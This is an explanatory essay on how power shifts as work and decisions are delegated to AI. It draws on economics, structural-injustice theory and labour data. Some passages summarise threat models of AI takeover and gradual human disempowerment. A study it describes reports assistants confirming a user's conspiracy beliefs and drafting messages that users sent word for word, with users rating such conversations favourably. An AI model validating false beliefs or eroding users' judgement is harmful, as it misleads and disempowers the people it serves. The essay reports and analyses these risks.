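# Who gains power first as work and decisions pass to AI, and whether the early winners lose it later

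## Delegation, power and structural injustice: the background

Delegating to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving an AI system a task or decision that people could have handled themselves. This can shift power from some people to others, and some writers expect that if it goes far enough, people in general will have little power left. An imaginary firm can illustrate both effects.

An investment firm replaces its analysts with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents cost less and work through the night, and the owners keep the savings. The analysts lose their income. They also lose their small say in where the firm invests, because an analyst who thought a deal was rotten could refuse to write it up. Some years later, the agents make thousands of decisions a day for reasons nobody at the firm can follow. The owners still hold every share and can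 give orders, but they can no longer tell good decisions from bad ones. If they stopped to check each one, they would lose their clients to competitors who don't check.

The owners have kept nominal control, meaning the legal title or office, but lost effective control, meaning the ability to change what the firm does. They began as early winners. An early winner is any person, firm or state that gains power over others in the first stages of delegation, whether or not it keeps that power. An early winner that later loses that power is a transitional winner.

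The story raises two questions. The first is whether the early winners stay winners, which is a matter of forecasting. If a few of them do while everyone else loses control, the result is power concentration. If none do, the result is universal disempowerment, in which no human group, rich or poor, can steer large-scale outcomes. The second question is moral, and even a confident forecast would not answer it. It asks what kind of wrong happens at each stage and whether one theory can describe both. When the analysts lost out, the owners gained. When the owners lose out too, it is harder to point to anyone who gains. That may be a problem for Iris Marion Young's theory of structural injustice, which philosophers often use for harms without a single culprit, because its definition includes people who gain.

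### Power over others and power to bring things about

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "power", and the firm's story differs depending on which is meant. The paper is about AI systems that seize power outright, not about slow delegation, but its definitions do not depend on how power changes hands.

One person has power over another, roughly, to the extent that they can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. Such power need not harm anyone. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, and the players consent and become better players. Power over others amounts to domination when it is illegitimate. Bales stays mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, though one plausible sign is that the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. Having such power is enough for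 domination, even if the holder hasn't used it, as with a boss who could sack anyone on a whim but hasn't yet sacked anybody.

Power to bring things about is the capacity to do a wide range of things. Bales focuses on the part people need for a good life, such as getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding meaning. Bales calls individuals' loss of this capacity incapacitation, and humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops disenfranchisement. Humanity would not be fully disenfranchised under a single human dictator, because a human would still be steering civilisation. Complete disenfranchisement therefore corresponds to universal disempowerment rather than power concentration.

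Bales says domination has a dual nature, because whenever one party dominates, another is dominated. By contrast, people can gain the power to bring things about without dominating anyone. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer, the researcher can do more because they grow rich, and the patients can do more because they are healthy.

Bales uses the cure to show that one side can gain without another losing. For delegation, it matters more that people can lose without anybody gaining. In the firm's early years, the owners gain power at their staff's expense, because they can replace any remaining employee who objects to an order, and it is obvious who holds that power. Later the owners lose the ability to direct their own investments, and no analyst regains it. If every firm goes the same way, every owner and every worker can bring about less of what they want, and no person can bring about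 more. If people in that world are also dominated, someone or something must be dominating them, perhaps a small circle of humans, or perhaps the AI systems themselves (a possibility Bales examines at length). If there is no such party, people have lost power to bring things about without anyone gaining power over them.

Power over others also depends on third parties. The political theorist Maeve McKeown, in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), takes this point from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg. A teacher has power over pupils through grades only because parents, universities and employers take grades seriously. A landlord can threaten a tenant with eviction because courts and police will carry it out. Owners, rulers and whole economies have always needed other people in this way.

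### Gradual disempowerment

That need is the starting point of gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and states through step-by-step delegation, without a sudden AI takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies and governments give people much of what they want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because firms and governments depend on them. Firms have needed workers, and pay for work has made up about 60% of US national output for over a century. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys without force. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes depend on their citizens less and have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues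 argue that the same could happen everywhere if AI systems come to do the work, generate the tax revenue and staff the security forces, even if each system were aligned in the narrow sense of doing what its user asked.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday use of AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete first with teams of people and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents working alone. If the assistant pulls a team's output away from what its human members value, and the team still works faster than its rivals, important work can drift away from human values while humans are still doing it.

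Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. Absolute disempowerment means they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, in a world that may look very rich by economic measures.

In the economy, relative disempowerment would mean that the share of income earned from work falls towards zero, while people live comfortably on investments, state payments or a universal basic income. More and more economic activity would go into running AI systems. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets would stop producing some of what people need because other customers would pay more.

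Government follows a similar path. Under relative disempowerment, elections may continue, but politicians ask AI systems which law to pass, how to word it and even what the current law is. Under absolute disempowerment, citizens live under rules they cannot understand without AI help, in a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare cultural disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the surrounding countries.

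The investment firm's owners belong at the relative end, since they may be richer than ever when they lose control of the firm. Wealth alone is therefore poor evidence that an early winner still has power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk, allows that the same could happen to the whole species, with people staying numerous and prosperous and keeping formal authority but losing effective influence. Under the paper's definition, this disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. The paper scores human agency from 0 (none that matters) to 1 (strong), but the score does not measure how influence is distributed among people. A dictatorship and a democracy could in principle have the same score, so a forecast of humanity's total influence does not show which people hold it.

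The likelihood of all this is still disputed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) credits the gradual accounts with bringing the economy, politics and culture into a debate that had centred on the technology, but objects that they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline, such as organised resistance and open conflict. This criticism challenges the forecast but does not undermine the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment.

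### Structural injustice

Young (1949–2006), an American political theorist, wanted to explain how people can suffer an injustice when no particular person or institution is to blame. Her *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) opens with Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall and commutes more than three hours a day. She has to move because a developer is turning the building where she rents into condominiums. Apartments near the mall are few and expensive, and the suburban ones she can afford are mostly on the other side of the city, so she puts her savings into a down payment on a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from work, then learns that she must deposit three months' rent to secure it. Having spent her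 savings on the car, she can't pay the deposit and faces homelessness.

Young finds that none of the usual explanations fits Sandy's case. Sandy has a steady job and plays by the rules, so the trouble is not her fault. Nor is it bad luck, like a lightning strike, because anyone could predict a shortage of decent cheap housing in a city that leaves housing mainly to the market. There is also no culprit, since developers, mortgage lenders, home buyers, other renters and transport planners mostly did normal, accepted things, and an agent at the apartment-finding service even went out of his way to help. Nobody can trace which of their actions caused which part of Sandy's predicament. Jude Browne, in a chapter of the volume she edited with McKeown, suggests treating this untraceability as a defining feature of structural injustice, a stricter condition than any Young set.

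According to Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), structural injustice exists when people's combined actions within institutions "put large categories of persons under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation" and at the same time "enable others to dominate or give them access to an abundance of resources". People threatened with deprivation could lose the means to develop and use their capacities, which is close to Bales's power to bring things about, while domination corresponds to power over others.

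Both clauses contain an "or". Sandy's plight fits the first through deprivation alone, and people on the other side of the housing market can fit the second by having plenty of choice, without dominating anybody. But the two clauses are joined by "and", so the same processes must threaten some people and advantage others.

It is unclear how strictly Young meant that "and". Jonathan Wolff, another contributor to Browne and McKeown's volume, asks whether the two clauses are a strict definition, which would rule out structural injustice from which nobody gains, or only a sufficient condition, which would let structural injustice arise in other ways too. Wolff prefers the looser reading. He grants that domination, at least in the standard case, requires a dominator, but doubts that every deprivation must benefit somebody. He also separates structural harm from structural injustice. When millions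 of shoppers move online, many shops lose trade, but it is doubtful that a shop still making a decent profit has suffered an injustice.

McKeown disagrees with Young about how innocent the participants in structural injustice are. She thinks powerful agents have more room to act than ordinary ones, and she sorts structural injustices by whether powerful agents could foresee them, could remedy them or deliberately maintain them.

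| Type | Can people foresee the outcome? | Could anyone remedy it? | Do powerful agents keep it going on purpose? | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | No | No | No | Possibly climate change |
| Avoidable | Yes | Yes, but they fail to | No | Housing deprivation |
| Deliberate | Yes, they intend it | Yes, but they fail to | Yes, because they benefit | Sweatshop labour |

Young treats Sandy's situation as what McKeown calls pure structural injustice, but McKeown classes it as avoidable, because landlords could charge less rent and evict fewer people, and governments could change housing policy. She cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond's work on eviction. In US housing courts, 90% of landlords have lawyers, compared with 10% of tenants. A programme that gave families in the South Bronx legal aid between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of cases. Young also counted sweatshops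 as structural injustice, and McKeown classes them as deliberate, because clothing multinationals lobby and set industry standards to keep labour cheap.

McKeown doubts that any pure cases exist. She considers climate change the best candidate because stopping it may require a different economic system, which no single agent can create. But scientists foresaw climate change decades ago, so it fails one of her own tests for a pure injustice. The table has no row for an outcome that people can foresee but nobody has the capacity to prevent. Since she still considers climate change for the pure category, she seems to give capacity more weight than foresight.

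## Who has gained and who has lost so far

Official statistics measure income, wealth and jobs but not power, so most of the evidence about early winners is about money, and most of it comes from the United States. Handing work and decisions to AI could favour people who own capital, firms that build AI, states, and whoever adopts AI first. The most likely losers so far are young people looking for a first office job, though it is uncertain how much of their trouble comes from AI.

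### Owners of capital

When a firm replaces a clerk with software, the clerk's former wages go to the owners of the firm and the software. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) presents a model in which automation also raises the return on wealth in general, so people who already own assets get richer faster.

Textbook growth models rule this out. They assume that when returns rise above a fixed long-run level, households save more until the extra capital pushes returns back down. Moll and colleagues assume instead that fortunes sometimes disappear, for example because an owner dies without passing the money on. Capital then builds up less easily, and firms that want more of it have to keep paying more for it. In the simplest version of the model, the long-run return on wealth is

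*r* = *ρ* + *p* × *σ* × *α*

where *ρ* is the rate at which households discount the future, *p* is the yearly chance that a household loses its fortune, *σ* measures how strongly households prefer steady spending over time, and *α* is the net capital share, the part of income (after wear and tear) that goes to owners of capital. Automation raises *α*. With invented values of 0.04 for *p* and 2 for *σ*, a rise in the capital share from 20% to 30% would lift the return on wealth by 0.8 percentage points a year, for good. Some of the productivity gain goes to owners in this way, so wages can stagnate or even fall.

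Moll and colleagues then applied a fuller version of the model to the automation of routine jobs in the US since 1980. In the model, a standard index of income inequality at the very top rose from 0.54 to 0.65, which means the average income of the richest 0.1% went from about 3.5 to about 4.5 times that of the richest 1%. The increase in the index was about 75% of the rise other economists have estimated from the data.

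This evidence is weaker than it looks. Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation in their model to reproduce the fall in the labour share, the part of income paid for work. Their results therefore show how automation would affect inequality if it explained that fall, but they don't test whether it did. The study also concerns jobs that ordinary software and machinery took over. AI would have the same effect only if it replaced workers in a similar way.

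The labour share in US businesses outside farming fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*; Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). It had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), a report on a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. A separate measure, pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, stood at 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. This may become the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

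Most of the decline in the labour share came before the current kind of AI. The share began to fall about two decades before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Economists also blame offshoring, weaker unions and older forms of automation, and neither measure separates their effects from those of AI. Pay can also rise while the labour share falls. Output per hour was rising in spring 2026, so workers could have earned more while owners' income grew faster.

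Few households receive much of the owners' income. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the richest tenth own 88% of the shares that American households hold outside retirement accounts. This figure makes ownership look narrower than it is, because many middle-income households own shares only through a pension. But total wealth is also very unequal. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that the top 1%'s share is the highest in Federal Reserve records going back to 1989, and that the bottom half hold 2.3%.

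Owners can also lose these gains. The financial site 24/7 Wall St. reported in December 2026 that shares tied to AI had fallen sharply that autumn, and that the PHLX index of chip makers had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Most of that loss must have fallen on the households that own most of the shares, but it did not return any money to wages.

### Firms that build AI

AI firms are the only group whose gains certainly come from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. Forecasters with strong track records had expected only $90 billion by the end of the year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI, and much of it goes to a few very large companies.

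*Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a speech the Federal Reserve governor gave before the one Reuters covered, explains why a few firms might take most of the gains from AI. Drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, Barr notes that a company with more data and computing power can build a better model and spread the cost over more customers. AI also speeds up AI research, so the company with the best model has an advantage in building the next one. Earlier computing technology also tended to favour market leaders, but Barr thinks the advantage of AI leaders could be unprecedented.

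In this scenario, other firms and their employees would lose out because poorer access to the best systems would slow their productivity growth and leave them further behind. Barr presents this as a possibility, not a prediction. In the November speech, he said competition between AI companies has so far kept access fairly broad, according to IANS's *US* (2026). If competition continues, AI could become a cheap commodity, like internet access. AI firms would then be only temporary winners, because competition would pass their gains to their customers. This could happen without anyone losing control of an AI system.

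AI firms also depend on investors, lenders and chipmakers. A developer that needs a new data centre has to persuade investors or lenders that the centre will be profitable. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risks, with the largest cloud companies on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. Most developers buy their chips from Nvidia, which relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Google designs its own AI chips, but TSMC makes those too. In September 2026 several heads of AI firms called for slower development, which suggests they do not feel free to set the pace alone.

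Private ownership gives some individuals a great deal of power inside these firms. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares but has about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Outside shareholders who dislike his AI strategy can sell their shares, but they can't outvote him.

### States

Governments can gain power from AI without earning anything from it. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues studied how local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems. These governments bought more after local unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts later developed more products for commercial customers. Officials and AI firms both gained, at the expense of would-be protesters. The study is better evidence that AI shifted power than any labour-share figure, because it tracks what happened after particular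 governments bought particular systems.

Automated administration can also give officials power over people who can do little to challenge them. From 2015, an Australian scheme called Robodebt compared welfare payments with averaged yearly income from tax records and sent out debt notices by computer. People whose income varied during the year received demands for money they did not owe, and had to prove the debts were wrong. The scheme affected hundreds of thousands of people before the government abandoned it and repaid the money. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, so it shows a danger of delegating official decisions in general. It also harmed the government, which lost a court case and faced a royal commission.

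States also have power over AI firms. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. Few other governments could do the same, since most countries neither make advanced chips nor have a leading AI developer. A government that buys its AI from a foreign company may gain power over its citizens while becoming more dependent on that company.

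The larger worry about states is what happens if AI pays for them. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in oil countries, which they call rentier states. Rent here means income from controlling something scarce, such as an oil field. In 1987, the economist Hazem Beblawi defined a rentier state as one with an economy in which rents predominate and come largely from abroad, only a few people work to produce them, and the government receives most of the money.

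A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because educated and healthy workers pay more tax. It also has to get people to pay, and taxpayers can demand a say in return. Oil money weakens both this incentive and taxpayers' bargaining power. It lets the government keep taxes low, buy support with public jobs and pay for a large police force.

Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Some countries may have had both oil and autocratic rulers without one causing the other. Norway was already a stable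 democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025. They expect that once AI can do most people's work, powerful actors will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. A company that no longer needs staff has no reason to train them, and a government that can tax AI companies has less reason to educate future workers. Drago and Laine expect firms to stop hiring juniors first, then replace more senior staff as AI improves, and eventually have little need for anyone below the top.

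The argument assumes only that the powerful respond to where their income comes from, not that they are cruel. But they can have other reasons to look after the population, such as elections they might lose or a fear of revolt. The comparison with oil is therefore most convincing if AI also weakens those reasons, for instance by taking over the work of police and soldiers. Even then, Drago and Laine's argument by itself leads to power concentration, because the people who own or tax the AI systems still decide what to do with the proceeds.

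No state is yet in this position. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. AI income also fails to meet Beblawi's last condition, because it goes to companies and reaches the government only through taxes or part-ownership. If wages kept shrinking as a share of national income, though, governments would need to raise more from capital and would more closely resemble oil states.

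### Early adopters

Workers with more education use AI more. In the Federal Reserve's latest household survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of workers with a high school education or less, according to Barr's July speech. Use is also higher in richer countries. Microsoft researchers estimated that about a quarter of working-age people there used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 14% in poorer countries.

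Large firms seem to be well ahead of small ones in using AI. Yardeni's *Fed Officials on AI* (2026), a table of remarks by central bankers, reports that the share of large firms using AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Among US firms of all sizes, only 17% to 20% used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports. This gap probably overstates the difference in practice, since a large firm can count as a user even if only one department has tried AI.

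There is good evidence that AI can raise output. In one experiment Barr describes, college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first without AI and then with it. AI cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. The people who had done worst without AI improved the most. AI may therefore narrow the performance gap among its users, even while it widens the gap between them and everyone else.

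Whether workers who get faster with AI also earn more depends on their employer. If a firm gives everyone an AI assistant and expects 40% more reports, its workers produce more without gaining pay or free time. Adopting early also stops being an advantage once rivals catch up. Non-users may even be better off if AI mostly replaces the people whose work it can do. Barr points out that better-educated and better-paid workers are the most exposed to AI, which could help them or take their jobs.

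Early adopters could also become more productive while relying less on their own judgement. The best available data on this come from *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by four researchers at Anthropic, the research group ACS and the University of Toronto. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude assistant from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One Claude model removed those with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest for signs that the user might be led to false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or let the assistant take decisions that depended on personal values. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

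Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's belief that relatives and government agents were conspiring against them. In other conversations, users asked the assistant what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send its messages word for word.

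These numbers measure the potential for harm. Actual harm appeared to be even rarer. There were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users who had sent messages the assistant wrote later said "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, because a user who regrets taking advice may never come back to say so.

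*Who's in Charge?* does not measure output, so it cannot show that people became more productive as their judgement got worse. Its breakdown by subject gives some reason to doubt that they did, because the risk was lowest where assistants do most of their paid work. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The study also does not count losing a skill as disempowerment in itself. A driver who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars still gets where they want to go. An office worker who can no longer tell whether a financial model makes sense has lost something more important, but a study of single conversations would have trouble detecting that loss.

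The study also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This finding matters more for the long run, because developers who train assistants on what users like in the moment may encourage the behaviour that weakens users' judgement. The share of such conversations in user feedback also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people giving feedback may have changed too.

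### The missing office jobs

Employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the US in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them, about 20%, to AI, according to 方. In all of 2025, they attributed 54,836 cuts to AI. But in October 2026 they attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI, the lowest monthly figure of the year. These figures are based on the reasons employers give, and a company may prefer to tell investors that it is automating than that its sales are poor.

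Jobs that firms never advertise are harder to detect than dismissals. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million its pre-pandemic trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that works on retraining (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, firms have shrunk mostly by hiring fewer people, not by dismissing existing staff.

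The size of the gap depends heavily on the method. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, compared employment in a group of office-heavy industries with their pre-pandemic trend and found a shortfall twice as large, about 3 million jobs. Levanon presents this as an approximation and says the true number might be 2 million. Any such estimate assumes that employment would have kept growing at the old rate without AI, which is a strong assumption when the workforce was barely growing. Federal Reserve governor Barr noted in a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, that job creation had been near zero over the past year, and so had growth in the number of people available for work.

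The report's researchers name two further causes. Firms hired heavily during the pandemic and may still be shedding the excess, and higher interest rates have made expansion more expensive. Interest rates began to climb in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so the timing of the decline doesn't show which of the two caused it. Levanon argues that pandemic hiring is a poor explanation for a gap that is still growing, but this argument doesn't rule out interest rates or weak demand.

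RAISE US also has interests that could bias it. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and it has more than $500 million to spend on helping workers adapt to AI (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). That gives it a reason to see AI as a serious threat to jobs, and perhaps to see retraining as the answer.

Comparing different kinds of workers gives stronger evidence than comparing total employment with a trend. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. They compared workers within the same firm, so a general slump at a technology company could not explain the result. Employment of older workers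 in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. This makes interest rates a less convincing explanation, since they would have to reduce employment of young workers in exposed jobs but not of their older colleagues. However, firms may have hired too many young workers for those jobs in 2021, which could also explain the fall.

Job advertisements show a similar but milder pattern. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, Irwin and Brown report. In the economy as a whole, it hardly changed. In New York City, entry-level hiring for technology jobs has fallen sharply, according to the Center for Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC’s Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026). The consultancy PwC has found that entry-level jobs have mostly become harder to get rather than disappeared,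 Lichtenberg reports in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'* (2026). Employers now ask beginners for skills that people used to learn on the job, so graduates without those skills are still turned away.

However, finance and professional services, both exposed to AI, led a rise in US job openings in October 2026, according to Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. The overall rate of openings was 4.6%, up from a low of 4% in December 2025. Hiring had not picked up, so the improvement may not last. In November, Barr concluded that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far but that there were signs of it replacing young and inexperienced ones. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it does not show that AI is to blame for all 1.5 million missing jobs.

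A young person who can't get a first job loses influence and experience as well as a salary. In the imaginary investment firm, an analyst could refuse to write up a rotten deal. Someone the firm never hires doesn't get that chance, or the experience that would later let them check an AI agent's work. People who have jobs also lose bargaining power when firms stop hiring, because they have fewer places to go if they dislike an order. The economist Gene Sperling, whom Irwin and Brown quote, argues that workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions.

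### Income and control

People can gain income from AI without gaining any control. A teacher whose pension fund owns shares in AI companies may retire on more money, but the fund's managers cast the votes. Zuckerberg, by contrast, has far more control over Meta than a stake the size of his would normally bring. When share prices fell in autumn 2026, both lost wealth, but Zuckerberg kept all his votes.

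States can gain control while spending money. A local government in China, for example, pays for facial recognition and gets less public unrest. A worker may instead earn more but lose some control. A consultant who uses an AI assistant may be paid more and slowly come to rely on its judgement, and the higher pay would make that loss hard to notice.

The control in these examples is mostly power over other people. A founder outvotes shareholders, a police force identifies protesters, and an employer with plenty of applicants can be strict with staff. Effective control over AI systems is different, and neither revenue nor share ownership measures it.

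## The case that the early winners keep their power

Writers who expect power concentration argue, roughly, that if AI systems do what the people who own them and the people who command them want, neither group has an obvious way to lose its position. Economists have worked out the argument about ownership in detail, but the argument about command depends more on judgement.

### When machines can replace workers

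In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a much-discussed version of the ownership argument. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that the rich pull ever further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts them. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so when owners accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. If robots could swing the hammers, accumulating capital would no longer push returns down and wages up.

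The strength of the correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, *ε*, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, *ε* is 2. The constant-elasticity production function gives output *Y* from capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y* = (*b* × *K*^*q* + (1 − *b*) × *L*^*q*)^(1/*q*), where *q* = 1 − 1/*ε*

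Here *b* is the weight of capital in production. If machines and workers each earn what one more of them would add to output, the capital share is

*b* × *K*^*q* ÷ (*b* × *K*^*q* + (1 − *b*) × *L*^*q*)

Suppose *b* is 0.3 and capital rises from 1 unit per worker to 100. If *ε* is 2, then *q* is 0.5 and 100^0.5 is 10, so the capital share is 3 ÷ 3.7, or about 81%. If *ε* is 0.5, then *q* is −1 and 100^−1 is 0.01, so the capital share is 0.003 ÷ 0.703, or about 0.4%.

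| Per worker | 1 unit of capital | 100 units, *ε* = 2 | 100 units, *ε* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 13.69 | 1.42 |
| Wage | 0.70 | 2.59 | 1.42 |
| Owners' income | 0.30 | 11.10 | 0.006 |
| Capital share | 30% | 81% | 0.4% |

If the number of machines grows a hundredfold and *ε*, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, is 2, workers earn nearly four times as much as before, but their share of income falls from 70% to 19%. Rising wages are therefore not evidence against Trammell and Patel. If *ε* is 0.5, the same increase in machines cuts their owners' income to about a fiftieth of what it was.

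Most researchers estimate that *ε* is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the US. They claim that AI will change this. The existing estimates can't confirm or refute that claim, because they come from a world in which every machine needs people somewhere.

Other economic models give similar results. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the literature and finds that fully automating production robustly lowers labour's share of income. In a model by Restrepo (2025), that share falls to zero even if some jobs are still done only by people, because growth no longer depends on those jobs. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Change is slower in Jones and Tonetti's model, where tasks are poor substitutes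 for one another, so the few that people still do hold back the whole economy even after machines have taken over most tasks.

### Why the most patient owners pull ahead

A high capital share enriches owners as a group, but some owners will do much better than others. Suppose capital earns everyone 10% a year. If one owner reinvests 90% of that income and another reinvests 50%, their fortunes grow at 9% and 5% a year. If they start with equal fortunes, after 50 years the first will have about 74 times the original sum and the second about 11.5 times, which makes the first about 6.5 times as rich. After a century, the first will be more than 40 times as rich.

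Until now, such gaps have not grown forever because returns fell as capital accumulated, new entrepreneurs overtook old money, heirs squandered their inheritance and foundations gave money away. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to stop returns from falling. It would also replace human entrepreneurs with AI systems that somebody already owns. Heirs could still squander their inheritance, but rich families could guard against this with trusts that stop their descendants from spending the money.

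Who keeps their wealth also depends on how much risk they take. In a bet that pays even money and wins 60% of the time, someone who stakes everything on each round has the highest average winnings, but less than a 1% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. The Kelly rule is to stake the fraction of your money that makes it grow fastest in the long run, which for this bet is a fifth and gives growth of about 2% a round. If everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

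However, mostly only large investors can buy into private firms while they are growing fastest, and those firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. So the eventual owners would be people who started rich, saved almost everything, took the right amount of risk and found a way to restrict what their heirs did with the money. Many of today's winners don't fit that description. An AI billionaire who spends freely or holds shares in the wrong company could fall far behind other owners. In this forecast, owners keep their power as a class, though any particular owner may lose it.

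Trammell and Patel think this would produce more inequality than any country has recorded. Economists measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has it all. The highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63, in 2014. They suggest the coefficient might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

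Rich countries would keep their lead as well. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines and know-how for workers who lacked them. If the machines no longer need workers, a large workforce attracts no investment, and the gaps between countries stay roughly as wide as the initial gaps in their capital. Oil and minerals would not help poor countries much, since natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

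### Machines that wear out

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could push the capital share up but doubts that it would reach 100%. People keep building machines only while a new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and to reward them for saving rather than spending. If returns ever fall too low for that, capital stops growing and the capital share levels off, perhaps at 70% or 80%.

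In the worked example, whether capital keeps growing depends on the hurdle, which is the share of their value machines lose each year plus the return savers want. When *ε* is 2, one more unit of capital adds 30% of its cost to output each year at the start and 11% once there are 100 units per worker, and this return never drops below 9%. If machines lose 5% of their value a year and savers want 3%, the hurdle is 8%, so capital grows forever. If machines lose 10% a year instead, the hurdle is 13%, and building stops at about 28 units per worker, with a capital share of 69%.

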